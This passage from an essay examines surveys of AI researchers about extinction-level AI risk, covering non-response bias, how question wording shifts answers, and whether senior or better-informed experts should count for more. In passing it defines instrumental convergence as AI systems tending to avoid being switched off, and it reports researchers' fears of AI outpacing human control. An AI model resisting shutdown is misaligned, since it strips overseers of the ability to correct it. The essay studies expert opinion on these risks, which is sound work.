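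At the other end of the scale, 10.3% said they had thought about it "a great deal". Grace uses this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community, who she agrees are probably more likely to take part. If we remove all of them and assume that every one was concerned, then of every 100 respondents, 89.7 would remain, and 29.7 of those (33%) would be concerned. So even if people from the safety community were far more likely to respond than their colleagues, they could explain only a small part of the result.

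The matching medians can hide differences between the groups, because respondents favour round numbers. A group can have a median of 5% whether 30% or 45% of its members answer 10% or more. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a median of 9%, so interest and concern are related to some extent. The defence also addresses only worried people who were keen to answer. It doesn't account for sceptics who had thought about the matter, dismissed it and refused to take part, since they would not appear in these figures.

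### People who refused

Some researchers refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 Grace's team gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link where they could say why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what such research might lead to, such as calls to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace says this tiny poll suggests that roughly 10% of non-respondents might have such motives, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it were, and if all of them were unconcerned and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share would be about 37% instead of 40%.

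The best-documented refusal came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his book *What Computers Can't Do*. He had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference whose participants Müller and Bostrom surveyed. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", he told them, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To prevent such refusals, their letter to the most-cited authors had asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, and warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". The survey's response rate was 31%. The letter also said that the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so it revealed far more to recipients than Grace's emails did.

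Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. Müller and Bostrom compared these three with the earlier respondents only on when they expected high-level machine intelligence, and found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. Three answers are too few to settle that question, and the comparison doesn't cover harm. The 25 who still didn't answer may also be the people whose views differ most from the respondents' views.

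A more worrying pattern is that, among the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed, those with higher response rates also gave an existential catastrophe a higher average chance. Participants in the general intelligence conferences answered at a rate of 65% and gave an average chance of 24%. The figures were 49% and 18% at the Thessaloniki conference, 29% and 8% among the most-cited authors, and 10% and 6% in the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom explain the response rates by saying that the first two groups knew who was asking, having attended conferences that the pair organised or hosted.

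The four groups differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the most worried people *within* each group were the most likely to reply. But we would expect this pattern if interest in the subject raised both the response rate and the level of worry. Grace's vague invitation, payments and use of publication lists all leave less room for that effect, so her results deserve more trust than the earlier survey's overall average.

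A 2022 survey by a different team, cited by Grace and colleagues, offers a rough check on ESPAI. It covered researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, and 327 people took part out of a target population of 6,323. Of those, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The response rate, about 5%, was even lower than ESPAI's, and the question was different, but this survey also found a large worried minority.

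The evidence makes a threefold bias unlikely and a sixfold one very hard to believe. It can't distinguish between no bias and a factor of 1.5, so perhaps 30% to 50% of the researchers on Grace's list were concerned in 2023.

### Margin of error

The margin of error is how far a result is likely to be off because of chance in random sampling. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95 random samples in 100 will give a result within that distance of the truth. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, so pollsters usually quote it for that case.

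| Answers | Number | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 29 | ±18 |
| Bensinger's survey of people working on AI risk, 2021 | 44 | ±15 |
| ESPAI 2022, AI advances causing an extinction-level outcome | 149 | ±8 |
| ESPAI 2023, the same question | 1,321 | ±2.7 |
| ESPAI 2023, all respondents | 2,778 | ±1.9 |
| UCL, all analysed responses | 4,260 | ±1.5 |

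If half of Bensinger's 44 respondents held some view, the share in the group they came from could easily be 35% or 65%, a margin of 15 points either way. The margin would be nearer 12 points after adjusting for the fact that more than a third of the people he asked responded. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so halving one takes four times as many. The 2023 ESPAI question had thirty times as many answers as Bensinger's survey, but its margin is only about five and a half times smaller.

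The size of a population hardly affects how well a random sample describes it, unless the sample is a large part of the population. A random sample of 1,321 describes 165,000 researchers almost as well as it describes 20,000. The size of the field is therefore no reason to doubt that a few thousand answers can represent it. Beyond about 1,000 answers, random error is too small to matter in the dispute over whether the worry is mainstream.

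But the formula assumes that chance alone decided who is in the sample. In ESPAI and the UCL survey, most of the people invited chose not to take part, so the margin of error describes only a small part of the uncertainty and can make a biased result look precise.

### Why a large sample does not cure bias

Suppose again that concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to answer Grace's survey, so that 40% of respondents were concerned but the true share was 31%. With 2,778 answers, the margin of error would give a narrow range of 38% to 42%, and even the bottom of that range would be seven points too high.

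The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, showed how to express this kind of error exactly. For a sample of *n* people from a population of *N*, his identity is

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*.

The first term, *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between holding the view and being in the sample. In a random sample it is zero on average. The middle term depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample, and *σ* measures how much opinion varies. For a yes-or-no view held by a share *p* of the population, *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

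For Grace's survey, *N* is 20,066 and *n* is 2,778, so the middle term is about 2.5. With a true share of 31%, *σ* is 0.46 and the error is 0.092 (the roughly nine-point gap between 40% and 31%), so *ρ* must be about 0.08. People would not notice a correlation that weak by asking colleagues whether they had taken the survey.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (2023) defines a survey's effective sample size as the size of the simple random sample with the same mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distance from the truth. A random sample of *m* people has a typical error of *σ*/√*m*. Setting this equal to 0.092 gives an *m* of 25. So if concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer, Grace's 2,778 answers were about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people who all replied. If they were twice as likely to answer, the effective sample size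 falls to eight.

More invitations wouldn't have helped. As Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If Grace's team had written to all 165,226 authors on the UCL team's list and got the same 14% response, with the same 1.5-fold bias, they would have collected nearly 23,000 answers and could have reported a margin of error of 0.6 points. The result would still have been nine points too high, and only as accurate as a random sample of 25.

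His own example was the 2016 American presidential election. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and being in the sample was only about −0.005 in the survey data he used. Even with a correlation that small, a survey of 2.3 million potential voters, about 1% of those eligible, would estimate Trump's share of the vote no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400 in which everyone replied truthfully.

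Such a weak correlation distorts the result so much because the population is so large. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that in a random sample the correlation tends to shrink as the population grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. Chance alone would produce correlations of around 0.007 for Grace's 20,066 invitees, about a tenth of the 0.08 in the example, and correlations far smaller than 0.005 for an electorate of more than 200 million.

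A bias can also persist after pollsters know about it. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied Meng's method to a large survey on the 2024 election. Trump's voters were under-represented again, with a correlation of about −0.003 after a correction for turnout. Election pollsters can measure their error once they learn the true result. No later result will show what all AI researchers thought about extinction in October 2023, so the factor of 1.5 in these calculations remains an assumption.

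Even a random sample of 25 can be enough to reject the idea that hardly anyone is worried. If only one researcher in ten were concerned, fewer than one such sample in 10,000 would contain ten or more concerned people. But a sample this small is far too imprecise to show whether the share is 38% or 51%.

A small survey with a very high response rate would be an improvement. If a team picked 200 researchers at random and pursued them until nearly all had answered, the margin of error would be about seven points, with little room for non-response bias. Paying them $500 each would cost $100,000, about what Grace mentions spending on respondents. Even that may not persuade enough of them, given her experience with $100 and the 25 people who resisted Müller and Bostrom.

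Meng's data defect correlation applies to the estimate of a single figure, and people can use a biased survey for other purposes. *Big data, big problems* (2021) defends large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against critics who had called them "far more confident, yet also far more biased" than a smaller poll. It argues that the measure doesn't help anyone judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends, and that it leaves out errors unrelated to who is in the sample. Christiano similarly said of ESPAI that non-response interferes less with comparisons between questions than with the percentages themselves.

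Comparing answers to different questions works best when researchers assign the questions at random. Grace's team did this with the three direct questions about extinction-level outcomes, so the people who answered one version differed only by chance from those who answered another. Of the 655 asked about the next 100 years, 41% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of the 661 asked about human inability to control AI. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is about five points, which makes chance a poor explanation for the ten-point gap. Non-response can't have produced the gap on its own, so the questions themselves must have made a difference.

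## What the questions measure

If a few words can move answers by ten points, an answer of "5%" may not reflect a belief. The researcher may have held that view for years, or may have had no view until Katja Grace's team asked and then picked a small number to fill in the box.

### The wordings

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full text of the questions. For the general question, Grace's team told respondents to assume "for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist" and asked how "positive or negative" its overall effect on humanity would be in the long run. Respondents divided 100% probability among five kinds of impact. The best was an extremely good one, such as people's lives quickly getting much better, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them were a roughly neutral impact and impacts that were good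 or bad on balance.

The three direct questions all began "What probability do you put on" and named a possible cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause and the deadline.

| Wording that varied | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question, "extremely bad" impact | 5% | 9% | 38% |
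| "future AI advances" | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

About half the respondents got the question about AI advances with no deadline, and about a quarter got each of the other two direct questions. Each respondent saw only one of the three, so they couldn't adjust an answer to fit an earlier one. Because the team assigned the wordings at random, comparing the three groups shows how much the wording affects the answers.

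It also tests whether the answers are consistent. AI can't be more likely to cause a catastrophe within 100 years than to ever cause one, and the mean answer for the 100-year question was a little lower. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI also can't be more likely than one caused by AI in any way, yet its median was twice as high. Grace and colleagues had found the same reversal in 2022, with about 150 people answering each version. People often judge a specific story more likely than the broader category that contains it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The phrase "human inability to control" may have made the outcome easier for respondents to picture.

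The same respondents gave the worst outcomes a mean probability of 9% on the general question and 14% to 19% on the direct questions. On the general question, any percentage they gave to extinction had to be taken from four other options, which probably discouraged very high answers.

Grace treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. They support her main claim, since no wording produced a median near zero. But the share of respondents who gave 10% or more varied by 13 percentage points across the wordings, which the medians don't show.

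### Two dates for nearly the same event

Wording had a far larger effect on answers about timing. Grace's team asked some respondents when HLMI would arrive, meaning machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. They asked others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. One would expect the two dates to be closer, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

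The gap is 69 years, and it also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have taken "occupations" to include more physical work, or have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to think about feasibility.

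Another gap appeared among people who were all answering about HLMI, so misreading "occupation" can't explain it. Half of them gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave its chance of existing within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* is harsher, and takes the timing gap and two of the extinction questions as signs that "the experts aren't thinking carefully", because small changes in wording produced "vastly" different responses. That word fits the timing gap, between 2047 and 2116, but overstates the difference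 between the extinction questions, where the means were 16.2% and 19.4%.

The extinction answers could vary less, though, because a percentage has to fall between 0 and 100, while a date can fall anywhere between next year and never. Random assignment also reveals sensitivity only to what the researchers vary. Grace's team varied the cause and the deadline, but all four extinction questions asked for a percentage, so the agreement among the answers can't show what would happen if respondents had to express the same belief in another form.

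### Worry without a mechanism

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, received an invitation to the survey in 2023, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that the survey focused on how much to worry instead of careful risk analysis. He also objected to the instruction to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher takes for granted.

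That instruction can't have inflated the results much, because it applied to the general question and not to the three direct ones, which got higher answers. Someone who thought HLMI impossible could answer 0% to a direct question. Dietterich also said that almost any result could be used to support alarming conclusions. He has a point about small numbers, since even a median of 1% for the end of humanity would have made headlines, but a median of zero could not have supported such conclusions.

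Dietterich is right that the answers aren't risk analysis. An engineer who assesses a dam lists the ways it could fail and estimates how likely each one is, whereas Grace's respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey and didn't have to justify their answers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the broader case against basing government decisions on such estimates. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology already rests on a guess about its harms. But she also writes that people should often respond to the survey by commissioning more dedicated analysis, not by acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich wants funding for such analysis too. They disagree mostly over whether the survey was worth doing in the meantime.

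(Some researchers suspect that AI Impacts' funders, several of them tied to the effective altruism movement, influenced the framing. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. The questions are public, and a reader can look for bias in them without having to settle anybody's motives.)

Tim van Erven complained that the survey asks about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Two people who both answer 10% may therefore have quite different things in mind, perhaps an engineered plague and a slow transfer of power to machines. Their answers are little help in deciding what to prevent.

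But people can believe in a risk without knowing its mechanism. A passenger may distrust an airline without knowing which part of the plane will fail. More detail might not have produced lower estimates either. The 100-year deadline partly addressed van Erven's point about timing, and the median stayed at 5%. The question about control came closest to naming a mechanism, and it produced the highest figures. A survey full of vivid scenarios might well have drawn the opposite criticism, that it frightened people into giving high estimates.

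### "Extinction or similar"

None of the questions was about human extinction alone, although newspapers reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The direct questions also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, and the general question gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

Grace concedes that this can mislead, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability people gave. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in open-ended answers. She adds that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment". A respondent might associate extinction with weapons, and disempowerment with governments or companies handing over decisions until nobody can take them back.

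Grace and colleagues are a little less cautious in their paper on the 2023 survey. They suggest that, because the general and direct questions got similar answers, most of the "extremely bad" answers may refer to extinction or disempowerment rather than something milder. Similar medians are weak evidence for that, because many people choose 5% for all sorts of small chances. The safe way to report the result is to keep the whole phrase, even though it is clumsy.

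### What people mean by 5%

An answer of 5% may also mean "a small chance, I don't know". Respondents may have little practice with probabilities, and being asked for a percentage may lead them to think in whole numbers, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a million might write 5.

Grace doubts that people who answer 5% really mean less than 1%. She argues that a person who means one in a million and wants to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. And if 5% really means less than 1%, it is hard to say what the people who answered 10% or 50% meant.

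The spread of answers supports her. On the question about AI advances with no deadline, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range can't be below zero, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. Since people tend to pick round numbers, the range probably ran from 1% to 20%. In that case, about a quarter answered 1% or less, so many people who wanted to express a tiny chance were able to.

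On the general question, about a fifth of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%. If everyone who wrote 5% meant practically zero, the median would overstate their worry. But even if this whole group's answers were changed to zero, which would pull the median below 5%, 38% of respondents would still have answered 10% or more. That share is therefore better evidence than the median of how common the worry is.

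Asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 1,113 respondents answered "a lot" or "a great deal", and 621 answered "very little" or "a little". So by their own account, people are wrong to object that most respondents had barely thought about the subject. However, "a lot" only meant having thought enough to have one's own views, and a few evenings of reading might be enough for that. Many respondents probably gave a percentage that roughly expressed an attitude, something like "unlikely, but not so unlikely that I would ignore it". Such answers can be used to count how many people hold that attitude, but they are too rough to show whether the field's typical estimate is 3% or 7%.

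### One in thirty million

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity that provides the most serious evidence against percentage estimates. Specialists and generalists with good forecasting records exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither group persuaded the other much. The team also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI.

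In a follow-up, the team gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin flip (1 in 2), dying by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI, which were lower than before by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

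If AI researchers' answers could shift that much, the 38% would be weak evidence of worry, because someone who believes the chance is 1 in 30 million isn't really worried.

The team changed both the examples and the form of the answer at once, so it isn't clear which change affected the answers. In the comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader expected the "1 in X" form to lower the answers even with very few examples, because people mostly see odds used for unlikely events such as winning a lottery. To this reader, 0.1% feels like a low estimate and one in a thousand like a high one, though they are equal, so someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely" will pick a much smaller probability when answering in odds. Another reader had the opposite intuition and proposed testing this by pairing percentages with rare events and odds with common ones.

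The low answers don't obviously reflect what respondents believed any better than the high ones do. The median answer in the follow-up implies that AI is less likely to end humanity this century than a random baby is to become president. Some respondents may have believed that. Others may have looked at the examples, decided that extinction belonged with the freak events, and lowered their estimates to match.

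Grace gives three replies. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if it is real and widespread, someone would still have to show that the prompted answers are more reliable than ordinary ones. And people who have thought hard about AI risk must have come across examples of rare events, yet their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think a lot about AI risk *because* it worries them, which weakens the third reply.

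The 2022 survey of computational linguists offers better reassurance. It didn't ask for numbers, and more than a third of respondents still thought an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. Asking people whether they agree with a statement has its own problems, but the answers don't depend on the percentage scale. AI researchers are also better trained with numbers than the average graduate. So an effect anywhere near six orders of magnitude seems unlikely among them, though a factor of two or five is quite possible. Grace's team could measure the effect by giving a few hundred randomly chosen respondents the "1 in X" version in the next round.

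### A share of panellists is not a probability

Even a careful survey team can lose track of what it asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, surveys a panel of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In November 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days.

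The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. That percentage can differ a lot from the chance of each scenario, which the institute hadn't asked for. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, because people read such descriptions differently. On average, they should expect a share of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%. The institute's first report would have treated that 23% as the panellist's probability of rapid progress, more than twice the 10% they actually gave it.

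Readers pointed out the problem, and within weeks the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that a prediction about the panel's votes can be scored in 2030, while people may never agree on which scenario came true.

The correction makes the sentence accurate, but it can't show what each panellist had in mind. At least one admitted answering with their own probability of the scenario. The lowest option, "slow", already included household robots that can load a dishwasher, so a panellist who expected less could only predict votes for "slow". This was one question of 18, and the others may be fine. Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll had a cruder version of the same fault, since he asked for a date and reported it as an opinion about danger.

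### Closed and open questions

All the extinction questions in ESPAI are closed, meaning the researchers choose the subject and the respondent supplies a number. A closed question brings out opinions that people hold but wouldn't volunteer. It also shows respondents what the researchers think is worth asking about, and it can get an answer from someone who had no opinion before being asked.

The same team's list of eleven worrying scenarios illustrates both effects. For each scenario, more than 30% of the people who rated the list said it deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and for six scenarios, more than half did. Respondents could rate one scenario highly without rating another lower, and they could not rate worries that were missing from the list. Grace and colleagues also point out that they can't tell whether a high rating means that respondents thought a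 scenario would be especially disastrous or especially likely.

An open question lets people answer in their own words, and it can turn up things that the researchers wouldn't have listed. When Grace's team asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own line of work. But people rarely write down everything they think. The UCL survey asked only for each respondent's greatest worry, so it didn't record any others, and the results depended on how the team sorted the answers. Open questions can also lead people. "What one thing most worries you about AI?" assumes that something does, much as Dietterich complained that ESPAI takes HLMI for granted.

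A single survey could ask the open question first, before any list could suggest answers, and then the extinction question. Some respondents would presumably write about fake videos and then give extinction a 20% chance. The researchers could ask them what they meant.

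## Whose opinion should count for more

All respondents have equal weight in the percentages so far, so someone who published a first paper last year counts as much as Geoffrey Hinton. Equal weighting is right for a head count, but less obviously right for an outsider deciding what to believe, who would probably trust some of these people more than others.

### Two reasons to weight an answer

A correcting weight makes the respondents resemble the population they came from. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average invitee to answer the 2023 ESPAI, so each of their answers would have to count about 1.45 times (1 divided by 0.69) to give that group its proper share. An authority weight, such as counting every highly cited author ten times, makes some people's opinions count for more because of their rank, knowledge or record.

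In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 60% of the 100 senior researchers and 35% of the 900 juniors are concerned about an extinction-level outcome. That makes 60 concerned seniors and 315 concerned juniors, or 37.5% of the field. If each senior counts ten times, the concerned seniors have 600 votes, and the concerned share rises to 915 of 1,900 votes, or about 48%.

Suppose a survey team invites everyone, and 20% of the juniors answer but only 10% of the busier seniors. The team hears from 180 juniors, 63 of them concerned, and 10 seniors, 6 of them concerned, for a raw result of 36.3%. Counting each senior twice, to make up for their lower response rate, brings the result back to 37.5%. Anyone with a list of the field can check that weight by counting the seniors on it, but they can't use the list to determine whether a senior's opinion should count ten times as much as a junior's.

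This gives people a lot of freedom to choose the result they want. In the invented field, the concerned side is just short of a majority if each senior counts 13 times and has a narrow majority if each counts 14 times. A quote collection is the extreme case, because it gives full weight to famous people and none to everyone else.

A figure with authority weights is also no longer a share of people. In the invented field, 37.5% of people are concerned, so it would be false to say that 48% are. Someone who wants to know how common a view is should use only correcting weights. Authority weights can help an outsider decide which experts to defer to and how far.

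Many arguments about weights are also unnecessary, because weights can change the result only so much. However much weight the seniors get, the overall result can't exceed their own 60%. If the groups hold the same views, the weights don't change the result at all.

### Rank and citations

The argument for giving eminent researchers' opinions more weight is that prizes and citations tend to go to people who judged correctly what would work. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which they had continued for years while much of the field thought the approach was a dead end. An outsider could reasonably trust their judgment about where AI is going over a doctoral student's.

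Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* opens by contrasting Hinton and Bengio, who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, with LeCun, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1%. All three won the same prize for the same work, so their rank gives no reason to prefer one of them. A majority of the three are worried, but if one of them changed his mind, that share would move by 33 percentage points. Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public in earnest only in 2023, so a few years earlier the same three people would have looked fairly calm.

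In a broader test, Grace and colleagues broke down the 2023 answers to the general question by seniority. They used a cut-off of 5% instead of the 10% that defines "concerned" elsewhere.

| Respondents | Gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
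| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| In current field for 5 years or more | 54.4% |
| In current field for 10 years or more | 51.4% |
| In current field for 20 years or more | 48.0% |

Citations make almost no difference. Giving more weight to respondents at higher citation levels produces a result between 56% and 62%, however steeply the weights rise. Time in the field matters a little more, since counting only respondents with 20 years in the field gives 48%. Perhaps they have seen more predictions about AI fail. But the figure is nearly seven points higher for respondents who started a PhD by 2003, who had also been around for 20 years, so the trend looks less solid.

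The subgroups also seem to be small. The citation counts apparently come from the 369 respondents whose public records the team looked up, and in the paper's chart of timing forecasts the most-cited quarter consists of 57 people. A share based on 57 people has a margin of error of about 13 points. The safest reading is that senior researchers weren't much more or less worried than everyone else. (The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's older survey were calmer than the conference-goers, but about as worried as the Greek researchers.)

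### The climate comparison

Ranking experts can change a result a lot when the groups differ. In 2010, William Anderegg and three colleagues studied 1,372 climate researchers who had contributed to the main international climate assessment or had signed public statements for or against its conclusions. They classed 903 as convinced that humans were causing most of the recent warming and 472 as unconvinced, with three people in both groups. Then they ranked everyone by number of climate publications. The unconvinced made up about a third of the full list but only 2.5% of the top 200. This is one source of the well-known claim that 97% to 98% of the most active climate researchers agree.

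Critics objected that scientists who dissent from a dominant view may find it harder to publish and be cited, so a ranking by publications partly measures agreement with the majority. They also objected to dividing people into two camps by what they had signed, and some called the list a blacklist. The objection about publishing is fair in principle, but the bias would have to be very large to turn a third into 2.5%. Another weakness is that Anderegg's team built the list largely from signatures and authorship, so the third is not an estimate of how common doubt was among climate scientists.

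The method works less well for AI, even apart from the flat results in ESPAI. Anderegg's team counted papers about the climate, which was the subject in dispute. AI researchers earn citations mostly for building systems that work, and someone can be brilliant at that without having studied what happens when the systems become much more capable. Ranking researchers by their papers on AI risk would solve this problem but bias the result, because people who write such papers usually chose the subject because they were already worried, as Bensinger's respondents probably did.

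### Knowledge of the arguments

Perhaps people who know the arguments about risk should count for more, whatever their rank. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who draws a comparison with computer security: "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert."

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract has 21% who "had heard of" the idea, but the detailed results imply that at least 37% knew something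 about it.)

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety concepts. Among those at least fairly familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Since 78% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

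Field also asked whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", and 43% agreed. That share and the 78% add up to more than 100%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These people think that researchers should take catastrophe seriously and that others exaggerate the risk, which is a sensible position and one that more reading might not change.

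The link between knowledge and concern is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The subgroups were also tiny. Roughly 26 people knew scalable oversight well enough to count, so 15% of that subgroup is about four people.

About ten of the 111 were AI safety researchers, and most came through a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. They know the vocabulary because of their jobs, and they were by far the most worried. Suppose all ten were among the 26 in the more familiar group and none thought we could always turn the AI off. Then four of the other 16 thought we could, or 25%, and the gap with the less familiar group shrinks from 26 points to 16. The remaining gap may be real, but 16 people are too few to establish it.

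People may also study the subject because they are already concerned about it. Few ordinary machine learning courses teach the phrase "instrumental convergence", and many of the people who know it presumably learned it because they were already worried. Prior concern may likewise explain why ESPAI respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher estimates.

(Grace and colleagues also report a much more striking comparison, in which 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. It is best not to quote this. Another table in the same paper puts the median answer of people who had thought more at 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.)

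Field ran a small experiment that could help separate cause from selection. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short passage chosen at random. The passages included Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, a dramatic essay about AI in the near future, and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. A better version would pay randomly chosen researchers to spend a week on the arguments for and against.

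A test used to weight opinions would need to include the arguments against worry, because Field's questions measured only knowledge of the worried side's vocabulary. A sceptic could also weight people by their knowledge of standard machine learning ideas, such as Markov random fields. The concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with such ideas than the others, so this would lower the average level of worry.

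### Closeness to the work

Researchers inside the leading companies can see systems that nobody outside has used, which is a good reason to listen to them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected this gap in access to grow, with companies or governments increasingly keeping the AI systems that are best at coding and research for their own use.

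Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would speed up every other danger, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

Twenty out of 25 is 80%, but that figure doesn't represent AI researchers as a whole. The team invited 182 people, found through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, conference workshops, and personal contacts, some of them made in a training programme for AI safety. Most of the people they reached had a professional interest in self-improving AI or knew someone who did. Field and colleagues say they make no claim about a consensus.

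The interviews are more useful for understanding people's reasons. Doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds appear in 16 of the 25 transcripts, so at least 11 of the 20 must also have expressed them. People can therefore rank a risk among the gravest while doubting that it will arrive in its most dramatic form.

The clearest disagreement was between company and university researchers. Most company researchers saw a clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement. Academics were more likely to see large obstacles, such as AI's weakness at coming up with original ideas, and to have little concern about the risk.

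Some of the participants' explanations for this divide favour the company side. One former company researcher credited "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", having watched arguments about what AI couldn't do turn out to be false. Others described scepticism as a habit at universities, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that is right, academics may have thought less about the subject because doing so was bad for their careers.

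Other explanations weaken the case for giving company staff's opinions more weight. Some participants said that "deep believers" leave universities to join the leading companies. If so, company staff may have held their views before they saw anything unusual. Sceptical participants added that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

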